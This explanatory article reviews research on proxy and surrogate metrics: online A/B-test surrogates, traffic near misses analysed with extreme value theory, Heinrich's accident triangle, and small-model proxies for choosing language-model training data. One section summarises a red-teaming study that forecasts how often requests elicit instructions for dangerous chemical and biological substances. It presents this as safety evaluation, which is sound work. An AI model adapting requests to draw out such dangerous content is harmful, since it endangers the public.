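Clicks are a better guide than return visits in tests with fewer than about 320,000 users, and return visits are better in larger tests. Adding users to even the smallest test barely improves clicks as a guide, because they are limited by how well they align with the outcome.

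Tripuraneni and colleagues use the same idea to weight the proxies in a composite, choosing the weights that maximise the composite's quality. This is mathematically the same problem as choosing the portfolio of shares with the best return for its risk. The method won't give large weights to two proxies that carry nearly the same information, just as an investor gains little from holding two shares that always move together. The researchers built composites from 307 tests of a recommendation system, with different weights for tests of different sizes.

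Chou calculated weights for a Netflix programme in which the target metric, plays, was available during the test but noisy. Clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays. For tests with fewer than about 2 million people per group, the best weighting used only clicks. At 5 million, the typical size, it was 52% clicks and 48% plays, and at 25 million it was about 90% plays. These figures come from only 15 tests with 50 treatment groups, so the percentages are uncertain. A company that requires stronger statistical evidence before launching should also put more weight on clicks, because a noisy metric rarely reaches a high threshold.

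### The early value of the same metric

The simplest candidate is an autosurrogate, the short-run value of the same metric the company wants to predict in the long run. If that metric is daily use over six months, the autosurrogate is daily use in the first week or two, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop broadly agreed that it is often hard to beat. It needs at most one weight, which a company can estimate even with few long tests. It is also easy to explain, and participants were wary of elaborate indices because managers lose trust in a number when nobody can explain why it moved.

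The main public evidence comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. For 1,098 treatment groups from 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, they tried to predict each treatment's effect on a metric averaged over 63 days. Their predictor, called an autosurrogate, was a weighted sum of the metric's daily values over the first 14 days. They learned the weights either from the same users' behaviour before the test or from a similar test, with very similar results.

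The 95% agreement mentioned in the first section comes from this study. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant in either direction. Guessing "not significant" for every treatment would have been right that often. The 14-day and 63-day results also share users and two weeks of data, so some of the same random variation affects both.

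The figures for launches are more informative. Of the treatments that Netflix would have launched based on the autosurrogate, 79% had a significantly positive effect at 63 days, and none had a significantly negative one. The autosurrogate identified 65% of the treatments that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for the missed launches, while a two-week cycle allows up to four times as many. The comparison assumes that the extra tests cost little and that the additional ideas are as good as the current ones.

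Some outcomes have no obvious autosurrogate, such as monthly active users in a one-week test. Autosurrogates also work badly for infrequent purchases such as travel bookings, where searches may be a better sign of intent. The right conversion factor also varies a lot. At Pinterest, adding badges raised daily use by 7% at first but only 2.5% later, a factor of about 0.36. In an advertising test at the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

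### When the sign reverses

A wrong conversion factor matters less if the direction is right. Most workshop participants thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, and that published accounts exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find a test in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. But requiring both effects to be significant is a demanding definition of a reversal, since many long-run effects are too small to be significant.

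The known reversals mostly involve a few kinds of change, especially changes to the quality of what people see. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a Facebook test that removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. The most important of these terms penalized clickbait and pages built to show advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

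YouTube made the opposite change, lowering the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style", and saw the opposite pattern. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group without the change. Both accounts are secondhand, drawn from an internal document and two books, and neither gives the size of the long-run effect.

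An experiment at the search engine Bing suggests how such reversals happen. When Bing deliberately made its results worse, people at first put more effort into refining their searches, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. More activity in the first weeks can therefore mean that the service has got worse.

An autosurrogate would have given the wrong answer in both the Facebook and the YouTube case, because early activity moved in the opposite direction from the long-term outcome. Such reversals are rare overall, but a team that works on content quality can't rely on that. It could add a quality score to its composite, and participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop generally believed that many such scores raise long-term retention. But to learn the right weight from experiments, the team needs long tests of quality changes.

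### Which experiments run long

Companies don't choose their long tests at random. Sigerson and colleagues' participants said that teams usually end a test early when its effect is very large in either direction, and reserve long comparison groups for changes they consider especially important. A new test with a large short-run effect may therefore fall far outside the range of the tests used to fit the regression. Teams are also quick to stop treatments that look bad, so they have more evidence about what follows an early gain than about what follows an early loss.

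This selection could also hide reversals. A company that stops every test with an early loss will never find out whether any of those losses would have become gains, as YouTube's did. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce. Keeping a random sample of tests running, including some that look bad, would help show how often early losses reverse, though it would give some users a worse service for months.

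Even a representative archive may not cover the next idea. Participants generally agreed that a composite works only for the kind of experiment it came from, and that weights from notification tests could badly mislead a team testing a ranking. The notifications sent every seven days to raise day-7 engagement show why it matters how a change moves the proxy. If the first one goes out on day 7, it brings people back on exactly the day the company measures. Day 60 falls between the notifications on days 56 and 63, so they do much less for the outcome. The past tests that linked the two measurements presumably changed how much people wanted to use the service on any day.

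## Frequent precursors of rare events

A road junction may have only one crash a year, so engineers who change its traffic lights could wait a decade to find out whether the change helped. In the meantime, they can count near misses, which happen every day. But they have much less data for learning how near misses relate to crashes than a platform has for learning how early clicks relate to later use, because each of the platform's long tests ends with thousands of people who stayed or left.

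### Measuring a near miss

Traffic engineers call a near miss a conflict, meaning that two road users come so close in space and time that they risk colliding if neither changes speed or direction. They usually measure how close the two came by time-to-collision, the time left before impact if both keep the same speed and direction. If a car travelling at 15 metres a second is 20 metres behind one travelling at 5, the gap closes at 10 metres a second, so the time-to-collision is 2 seconds. If the rear driver brakes, the time-to-collision rises again. Analysts record the lowest value in each encounter and often treat anything up to 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict.

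Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving the point where two paths cross and the other reaching it. If a cyclist clears the point and a car arrives 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Time-to-collision can miss this case because the two may never have been on a collision course.

Observers used to count conflicts from the roadside, but software can now extract every vehicle's path from video. The simplest way to convert conflicts into expected crashes is a ratio. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, describes a 1991 comparison at a site where observers counted 665 conflicts in three days and records showed 378 crashes in the previous five years. If those days were typical, there were about 1,070 conflicts for every crash. At that ratio, a new layout that cut conflicts from 222 to 150 a day would cut expected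 crashes from 76 to 51 a year. But 142 of the crashes involved left turns, and the observers saw very few left-turn conflicts. If the new layout left those turns as dangerous as before, the ratio would overstate the benefit.

### Extrapolating from the tail

A ratio also requires years of crash records. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, offers a way to estimate the crash rate from conflicts alone.

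Analysts first choose a threshold, such as a time-to-collision of 1 second, and keep only the encounters that go below it. An encounter that reaches 0.7 seconds has an excess of 0.3. They then fit a curve to the excesses. For many kinds of data, if the threshold is extreme enough, the excesses roughly follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is negative, the tail stops at an excess of σ/|ξ|. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, so very large excesses are more common. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/m), where m is the mean excess.

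A crash happens when time-to-collision reaches zero, so the last step is to extend the curve to that point:

crashes a year = exceedances a year × P(excess > distance from threshold to crash)

Suppose a junction has 1,000 exceedances a year, a crash lies 1 second beyond the threshold, and the tail is exponential. If the mean excess is 0.125 seconds, the predicted number of crashes is 1,000 × e^(−8), or 0.34 a year. Overestimating the mean excess by 20%, at 0.15 seconds, nearly quadruples the prediction to 1,000 × e^(−6.67), or 1.27 a year.

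The method can still save a great deal of time. The mean of 1,000 independent exponential excesses has a standard error of about 3%, which leads to a standard error of about 25% in the estimated crash rate. Estimating the rate that precisely by counting crashes would require about 16 crashes, or 48 years of data at 0.34 crashes a year.

That comparison assumes an exponential tail. The next table keeps the mean excess at 0.125 seconds and changes only the shape.

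| Shape ξ | Predicted crashes a year |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 (the tail ends at 0.75 seconds) |
| −0.1 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 |

An estimate of ξ from 100 excesses has a standard error of about 0.1, so a sample of that size is too small to distinguish between neighbouring rows. Even with 1,000 excesses, shifting ξ by one standard error in either direction gives predictions from 0.14 to 0.63.

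A lenient threshold lets in ordinary driving, which may follow a different curve, and a strict one leaves too few conflicts to fit. Analysts usually plot the mean excess against the threshold and look for the point where the line becomes straight and the estimates of ξ and the adjusted σ stabilise. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) criticises this method as partly subjective and warns that it can change the results significantly. Conflicts also cluster, so 1,000 of them may contain less information than 1,000 independent events. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023), which examines signals that give pedestrians a head start, models the dependence between successive extremes.

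### Predicted and observed crashes

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, compared such predictions with police records for five junctions in Leeds. They wanted a method that would work for unbuilt roads, so they took conflicts from simulated traffic instead of video. The simulated drivers came from a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. The researchers simulated each junction five times, for an hour each time, and fitted a tail to the conflicts from each run.

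The averaged predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval for the observed crash rate at all five junctions. At the junction with the most crashes, the prediction was 4.25 a year and the observed rate was 2.67. This is a weak test because each junction had only one to eight crashes in three years, which makes the intervals very wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals.

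The predictions were also fragile. When Liu and colleagues pooled the five runs before fitting the tail, the prediction for one junction fell from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. At another junction, the fitted tail ended 0.23 seconds short of a crash, so the prediction was zero, but the police had recorded two crashes there.

The conversion to annual crashes is also questionable. It treats all 8,760 hours of the year as morning rush hour, which should make the predictions too high. The published formula also multiplies the probability that a conflict becomes a crash by the number of observation periods in a year, but not by the number of conflicts in each period, which should make the predictions too low. The agreement with police records may therefore be partly due to errors that cancel out.

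Even so, the conflicts were far more useful than the simulated crashes. Counting the simulated crashes directly gave 47,304 a year at the junction with 2.67. The model had learned from many real near misses but few or no real crashes. A standard simulator with rule-based drivers gave no useful predictions either, although earlier studies had more success after calibrating such drivers to the site.

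### Hard braking from connected cars

Roadside cameras cover only the places where they are installed, but cars with sensors and phones can record hard braking almost anywhere. *Framework for Highway Traffic Profiling using Connected Vehicle Data* (2022) describes one such dataset, which logs an event when a car's accelerometer reads more than 2.638 metres per second squared, roughly a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

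*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study in this section to compare a precursor with crashes. It matched hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes, about 1.7 million in total, on about 100,000 road segments in California and 66,000 in Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many segments as reported crashes did.

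Segments with more hard braking per mile had more crashes per mile in both states, after adjustment for road type, ramps, lanes and curves. Li and colleagues report regression coefficients, not a correlation: 0.23 for Virginia and 0.02 for California, on the logarithm of the braking rate. If that is the natural logarithm, a segment with twice as much hard braking has a crash rate about 17% higher in Virginia but only 1.4% higher in California. Both results are statistically significant, which is easy to achieve with so many segments. In California, a ramp goes with a crash rate about 3.5 times as high, so a map of ramps may be a better guide to danger than a small difference in braking. (Ramps also cause braking, so adjusting for them removes some of what the braking rate could reveal.)

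The braking data came only from September 2025, so the study can only detect risks that persist for years, such as a bad merge. One such merge near San Francisco had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average hard-braking rate for California freeways.

Smaller studies report stronger relations. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study of eight junctions with traffic lights that found a strong rank correlation between hard braking and rear-end crashes over 4.5 years. The relation was strong for braking more than 400 feet before the stop line, where drivers presumably expect hard braking less. With eight junctions, a correlation of 0.8 would have a confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.96. *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (2022) reports a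 high correlation across road segments in five US regions. It gives more weight to segments with more driving, because the crash rate on a quiet road is mostly chance.

All these studies compare places, so they show unit-level correlation, but engineers usually want to know whether a change to a road made it safer. In Indiana, hard braking fell by 14% after drivers at one junction could no longer turn left through gaps in oncoming traffic. Crashes probably fell too, but the braking data alone can't establish that. Automatic emergency brakes, for example, could increase hard braking while preventing crashes.

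### The accident triangle

Safety specialists have argued since 1931 about whether minor accidents can stand in for fatal ones. Herbert Heinrich, who had worked in insurance, claimed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle. He also claimed that all three kinds of accident have the same causes, so preventing the small ones would prevent the large ones.

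Wright points out that neither a constant ratio nor a changing one would settle whether the causes are shared. When a driver tries to beat a train over a level crossing, the cause is the same in a near miss and a fatal crash, but whether anyone dies depends on things like the speed and weight of the vehicles. By contrast, most of the injuries that kept people off work at one Dutch chemical plant came from activities such as walking and using the stairs, which have little to do with explosions.

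Studies that compare causes directly have reached different conclusions. Wright coded 240 British railway incidents for 21 causes and found that only three differed significantly in frequency between near misses, damage, and injuries or deaths. This is only modest support for shared causes, because a sample of that size could easily miss real differences. *Fatal and non fatal occupational accidents* compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 other serious ones and favored the view that their causes differ. A Dutch study by Bellamy suggests how both conclusions could be partly right. It found that fatal and non-fatal accidents had the same causes but in different proportions. For example, among explosions, ventilation had failed in 36% of the fatal accidents and 13% of the others.

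Another approach is to test whether minor incidents predict deaths. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They estimated how much each extra incident multiplied the odds of a fatal accident at the same mine the next year.

| Incident | Odds ratio | After adjusting for hours worked and other incidents |
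|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the raw relation exists because large mines have more accidents of every kind. After adjustment, ordinary injuries predicted almost nothing. Events in which nobody was hurt still predicted a little, perhaps because mines have to report only the dangerous ones, such as roof falls, explosions and hoist failures.

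Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, found no discernible association between recordable injuries and deaths in 17 years of data. They also found that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random. That much randomness could hide a real association, but it also makes the injury rate a poor proxy for a single company's safety.

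If minor injuries and deaths have different causes, a falling injury count can be badly misleading. Suppose a company has 100 minor injuries a year. Ninety come from trips, which cause one death for every 10,000 minor injuries. The other ten come from heavy machinery, which causes one death for every 100. The company should expect 0.109 deaths a year. Halving the trips would cut minor injuries by 45% but expected deaths by only 4%, while halving the machinery accidents would cut minor injuries by 5% and expected deaths by 46%.

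The obvious remedy is to count near misses separately for each hazard, or to count only those that could have killed someone. *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same*, a study of North American construction, supports the second option. A panel of experts looked for seven possible causes in each case without knowing how it had ended. Two of them, missing safeguards and a work plan that was absent or ignored, were more common in serious accidents than in minor ones. The panel found no differences between serious accidents and near misses that could have been serious. But the study defined those near misses as events that involved more than 1,500 joules of energy (about what an 80 kg person has after falling 1.9 metres) and had no direct safeguard, so the match on missing safeguards was partly a result of the definition.

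### Rare outputs of language models

A language model may answer billions of requests, but developers test it on only hundreds or thousands. If 1,000 test requests produce no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk using the test requests that came closest to producing a dangerous answer.

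Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses once may succeed on another attempt. The chance that a request produces the harmful output is its elicitation probability, p. The researchers can calculate p for a specific piece of text from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if the model never writes that text. They then convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and fit a straight line. A straight line means the scores have an exponential tail, as in the junction example. The researchers assume this shape, one of three that extreme value theory allows, rather than estimating it from the data. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, the forecast also depends on which requests are in the test set.

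Suppose 1 request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves each time the number of requests grows tenfold, so the line predicts 10⁻² for the top request in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the top one in 100,000. If the value for 1 in 1,000 had been 10⁻⁵ instead, the last prediction would be about 10⁻².

A developer may also want to know the chance of at least one harmful output across all requests,

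1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one request succeeds can be high even if no single request is very dangerous. With 100,000 requests that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, it is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against much larger sets. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores (the log-normal method). The table shows their average errors, converted from a logarithmic scale into factors, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

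| Forecast | Error with the tail method | Error with the log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of requests above a chosen probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 requests) | 20 | 320 |

The bell curve does worse because ordinary requests, which make up most of the sample, determine its shape. It also underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method, and underestimates are the more dangerous error. The factor of 50 partly reflects a few very large misses, since 72% of the tail method's forecasts were within a factor of 10.

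Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, but a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked whether the answers contained the key ingredient. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5, or 0.17 in absolute terms. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

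The researchers could check their forecasts because generating 100,000 requests took far less time than waiting for 100,000 conflicts at a junction. But they checked forecasts only for sets up to about a thousand times larger than the test, and a model in public use may receive millions of times as many requests as the test had. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests. People trying to get dangerous instructions can learn from each refusal and change what they ask, so their later requests may come from a distribution with a different tail.

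## Small runs and continuous scores in model development

Training a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so developers choose between collections of training text by training small models on each and comparing the results. Small models fail almost every hard problem, so a continuous score, such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer, often distinguishes the collections better than a pass rate.

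### Why accuracy stays near zero in small models

Suppose a problem takes 10 steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. If the steps are independent, the model solves the problem with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability of a correct step (p) | Chance of solving the problem | Log-probability of a correct step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | −0.69 |
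| 0.6 | 0.6% | −0.51 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | −0.36 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | −0.22 |
| 0.9 | 35% | −0.11 |

Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps, and a model must get every step right to solve it. Raising the model's accuracy on each step from 0.5 to 0.6 makes it six times as likely to solve the problem, from about 0.1% to 0.6%. But on a test of 100 such problems, there is about a 50% chance that the old and new versions both score zero. The log-probability of solving a problem rises by a similar amount with each 0.1 gain in per-step accuracy from 0.5 upward, so it shows early progress as clearly as late progress.

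On multiple-choice tests, small models stay at chance accuracy, which is 25% with four options. A model gets a question right only if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than each of the other three. Suppose more training raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 6% and that of a wrong answer from 3% to 7%. The probability of the correct answer has tripled, but the model still gets the question wrong.

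### Ranking training data with small models

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models predict which training data will produce the best larger model. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on each of 25 text collections. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,050 models. The target outcome was the average accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter (1B) models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

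Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of collections that a proxy ranks in the same order as the target outcome. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, and guessing would get about 150 right. Ranking the collections by the accuracy of 150M models got about 80% of pairs right, for roughly 2% of the target's compute. Each model trains on 100 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size. Even a perfect method would miss some pairs, because the 1B models' scores had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between seeds.

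Much smaller models can be useful if developers look at the probabilities they give to correct answers. With 0.01% of the target's compute, these probabilities predicted the winner more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, school science and programming. Probabilities help most in programming, where small models almost never write a correct program. Their pass rates therefore predict the winner only slightly better than chance, while the probabilities they give to correct programs predict it about 80% of the time.

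This advantage disappears as the small runs approach the size of the target. Within a factor of ten of the target's compute, accuracy tends to become a better predictor than the probability of the right answer, and the decision accuracy of that probability sometimes falls. This is probably because the probability also rises when a model becomes more familiar with a subject, as in the example where the right and wrong answers both became more likely. Once models can often tell right answers from wrong ones, a score that compares the two is closer to what the target evaluation measures.

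On two maths benchmarks, neither score predicted which 1B models would be more accurate. Decision accuracy rose above 80% only when Magnusson and colleagues also changed the target from accuracy to the probability of the right answer. This target is easier to predict, but a developer who wants a model that solves maths problems still doesn't know which data to use.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that small models can be informative even when they answer at chance. They compared models by loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. Across ten training sets, the losses of 57M models correlated strongly with those of 760M models, which used 175 times as much compute. With 40M models, the correlation was noticeably weaker on two of six test sets. Because the study used loss at both sizes, these correlations don't show how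 well small models predict a large model's accuracy.

Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models to select training examples for the 760M model. The selected data beat random data whatever the size of the small model, but the benefit began to shrink once the small model used only a quarter of the large model's compute. Selecting examples from a large pool means choosing among far more options than comparing ten finished collections, so it probably needs a better proxy.

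Checks of this kind are expensive. DataDecide took about 820,000 hours of GPU time, and its 1B target is itself small by current standards.

### Scoring a model on expert solutions

For reasoning problems, the choice of text for measuring the probability matters a great deal. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) introduced rBridge, which measures the small model's loss on each token of worked solutions from a much stronger model. It gives more weight to tokens the stronger model was confident about. The idea is that these tokens are more likely to be part of the reasoning than the formatting.

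One test compared a 1B model with a 13B model at many points during training, each time after both had seen the same amount of text. The table shows how well each score from the small model predicted the large model's accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Score from the 1B model | R² with the 13B model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own solutions | 0.49 |
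| Loss on the stronger model's solutions | 0.867 |
| The same loss with rBridge's weights | 0.874 |

Nearly all the improvement came from using different solutions, and the weights added very little. However, every point came from models trained on the same data mixture, and two scores that both improve during training will correlate even if neither reflects data quality.

On DataDecide's collections, which provide a more relevant test, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% using models with fewer than 100M parameters. Reaching the same accuracy with five other scores took 100 to 733 times as much compute. This result covers only two of the ten benchmarks, one on school science and one on common sense.

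*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) extracts more information from each expert solution by recording the probability the candidate model assigns to every possible next token, given the problem and the solution so far. If the expert's next token is "9", and the candidate gives it 20% and two other tokens 40% and 25%, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.6. The expert's token ranks third, so it counts as a hit when any of the top five tokens is accepted, but not when only the first is.

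Patel and colleagues calculate ten measures of this kind at each of the solution's last 1,000 tokens, then take a weighted average:

score = Σ (w_t × m_t) / Σ w_t

where m_t is the measure at token t and w_t is its weight. They use eight sets of weights, which emphasise, for example, rare tokens, common tokens or places where the candidate is uncertain. Ten measures and eight sets of weights give 80 scores. All of them come from a single pass through the solution, and the candidate doesn't have to write anything. The method needs only the expert's text, so a human can be the expert. rBridge also needs the expert's probabilities.

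Their first test was to rank 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks, mostly in maths, science and programming. The models had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters.

| Score | Average rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Loss on ordinary web text | 0.36 |
| One of the 80 scores | 0.54 |
| Combination of three scores | 0.78 |
| Combination of all 80 scores | 0.81 |

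The 0.81 figure comes from a combination whose weights Patel and colleagues learned from benchmark results. In each trial, they learned the weights from results on four benchmarks for a random 60% of the models, then used the combination to rank all 18 models on the other two benchmarks. They therefore tested it on new benchmarks, but mostly with models already used to learn the weights. A team also needs some benchmark results of its own to learn the weights.

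One score was enough for choosing training data. On DataDecide's 25 collections, it reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about 0.001% of the target model's compute. Ranking small models by benchmark accuracy took more than 10% of the target's compute to do as well, so Patel and colleagues report that the score needs roughly 10,000 times less compute.

That comparison uses a weak baseline, since savings on the same collections had already been large with the probability of the right answer and with rBridge. Patel and colleagues also picked the best of their 80 scores after seeing how each did on these collections, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

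### A proxy for one decision can fail at another

rBridge picks the better training data about 80% of the time, but across model families it is slightly worse than loss on ordinary web text. One likely explanation is that DataDecide compares models of the same design and size that differ only in their training data. If one of them gives expert reasoning a higher probability, the reason is either the data or chance. Models from different families also differ in size, in later training and in how they write. A model that solves problems well in its own style may give a low probability to another model's wording.

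This reverses the usual pattern in medicine and online experiments, where a proxy often predicts outcomes well across individuals but poorly across interventions. Here each training dataset corresponds to an intervention and each finished model to an individual, and rBridge predicts well only across interventions.

The best of Patel and colleagues' 80 scores also depended on the decision. For ranking model families, they most often selected a score that measures how frequently the candidate put the expert's token first, with more weight on rare tokens. For choosing data, the best score measured how often the expert's token was in the candidate's top five, with more weight on common tokens. Evidence that a score works for one type of decision is therefore a poor reason to use it for another.

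### Signal and noise

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) propose a way to check whether a benchmark is useful before paying for a large run, using only small models. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. The noise is how much one model's score varies over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average. If models score between 30% and 36% and a typical model's score varies by 1 point, the signal-to-noise ratio is 6.

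Across DataDecide's benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. A benchmark can have widely spread scores that fluctuate during training, or steady scores that are all nearly the same.

Heineman and colleagues raised the ratio on most benchmarks by replacing accuracy with bits per byte, the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. The table shows the effect when 150M models are used to predict the ranking of 1B models.

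| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, accuracy → bits per byte | Decision accuracy, accuracy → bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (maths) | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51% → 90% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68% → 95% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74% → 95% |
| SQuAD (questions about a text) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 60% → 62% |

These gains come partly from changing what is being predicted. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same score for the small and large models, so the 90% for Minerva MATH means that small models' bits per byte predict large models' bits per byte. Magnusson and colleagues had found that probabilities from small models could not predict large models' accuracy in maths.

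SQuAD shows a different limit. Its ratio is high with either score, but decision accuracy stays near 60%. Some collections apparently help small models more than large ones, and measuring the small models more precisely doesn't fix that. The ratio measures a benchmark's sensitivity, so it can be high even when results for small models don't match those for large ones.

Averaging a model's last few checkpoints also reduces noise. For a combined score over 30 benchmarks, this raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3%. Smaller tests are sometimes better than larger ones. A subset of 16 subjects from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, had decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the whole test because it left out the noisiest subjects.

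### Extrapolating to larger models

Ranking small models assumes that the order will stay the same at larger sizes. Developers can instead train several sizes on each collection and extend the trend, using a curve called a scaling law. A common method has two steps. It first fits loss L to compute C,

L = A/C^α + E

and then uses an S-shaped curve to convert loss into accuracy. This can predict that a collection that starts behind will overtake another one.

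Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none beat ranking models of a single size with the same compute. The curves for different collections often crossed, so a good forecast could have helped, but errors in the fitted curves presumably cancelled most of the benefit.

The second step is less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 benchmarks from an earlier study, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, accuracy got worse, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. The earlier study had already reported that average accuracy was predictable but individual benchmarks were much noisier.

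Patel and colleagues cite this result as evidence that most such curves fail to extrapolate, but Lourie and colleagues measured how well the curves fit, not how far their forecasts missed. Heineman and colleagues measured forecast error more directly, by fitting curves to results from models of up to about 1B parameters and using them to predict the accuracy of a 13B model. The forecast for the average of 30 benchmarks was off by 2.3% of the true value. The forecast for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was off by 39%, and the one for MBPP by 24%.

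Seemingly minor choices can change the trend. Lourie and colleagues found that a common-sense benchmark followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in another that used fewer answer options. They also show that two training datasets can swap ranks when researchers measure loss on code instead of web text. In January 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still described reliable prediction of benchmark results as a challenge.

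Scores on expert solutions may help here too. Patel and colleagues used such scores from the first 80,000 training steps of a 7B model to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps. Their forecasts were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points across ten benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. But they were the most accurate on only five benchmarks, and on one, their forecast missed by 6.9 points while the forecast from compute was almost exact. All ten results come from a single training run.

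### Stopping weak runs early

A developer can also train the real model for a shorter time. Suppose there are 81 candidate settings, such as different learning rates, and a full run takes 81 epochs (passes through the training data). Training every setting fully would take 81 × 81 = 6,561 epochs. Successive halving instead gives every setting a short run, keeps the best and trains those for longer. Despite its name, it can keep any fixed fraction each time, such as a third with a reduction factor of 3.

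| Round | Settings | Epochs each | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

This takes 405 epochs in total, about one-sixteenth of what training everything would take. If each surviving run continues from where it stopped instead of starting again, the total falls to 297.

The best setting only has to finish in the top third each time, so the early results don't have to rank the settings correctly. But it can still miss the top third if learning curves cross. Suppose the loss after t epochs is 2.0 + 2.0/√t for setting A and 2.4 + 1.2/√t for setting B. Setting A is better in the long run, but its loss is lower than B's only after epoch 4.

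| Epochs | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 3.15 | 3.09 |
| 9 | 2.67 | 2.80 |
| 81 | 2.22 | 2.53 |

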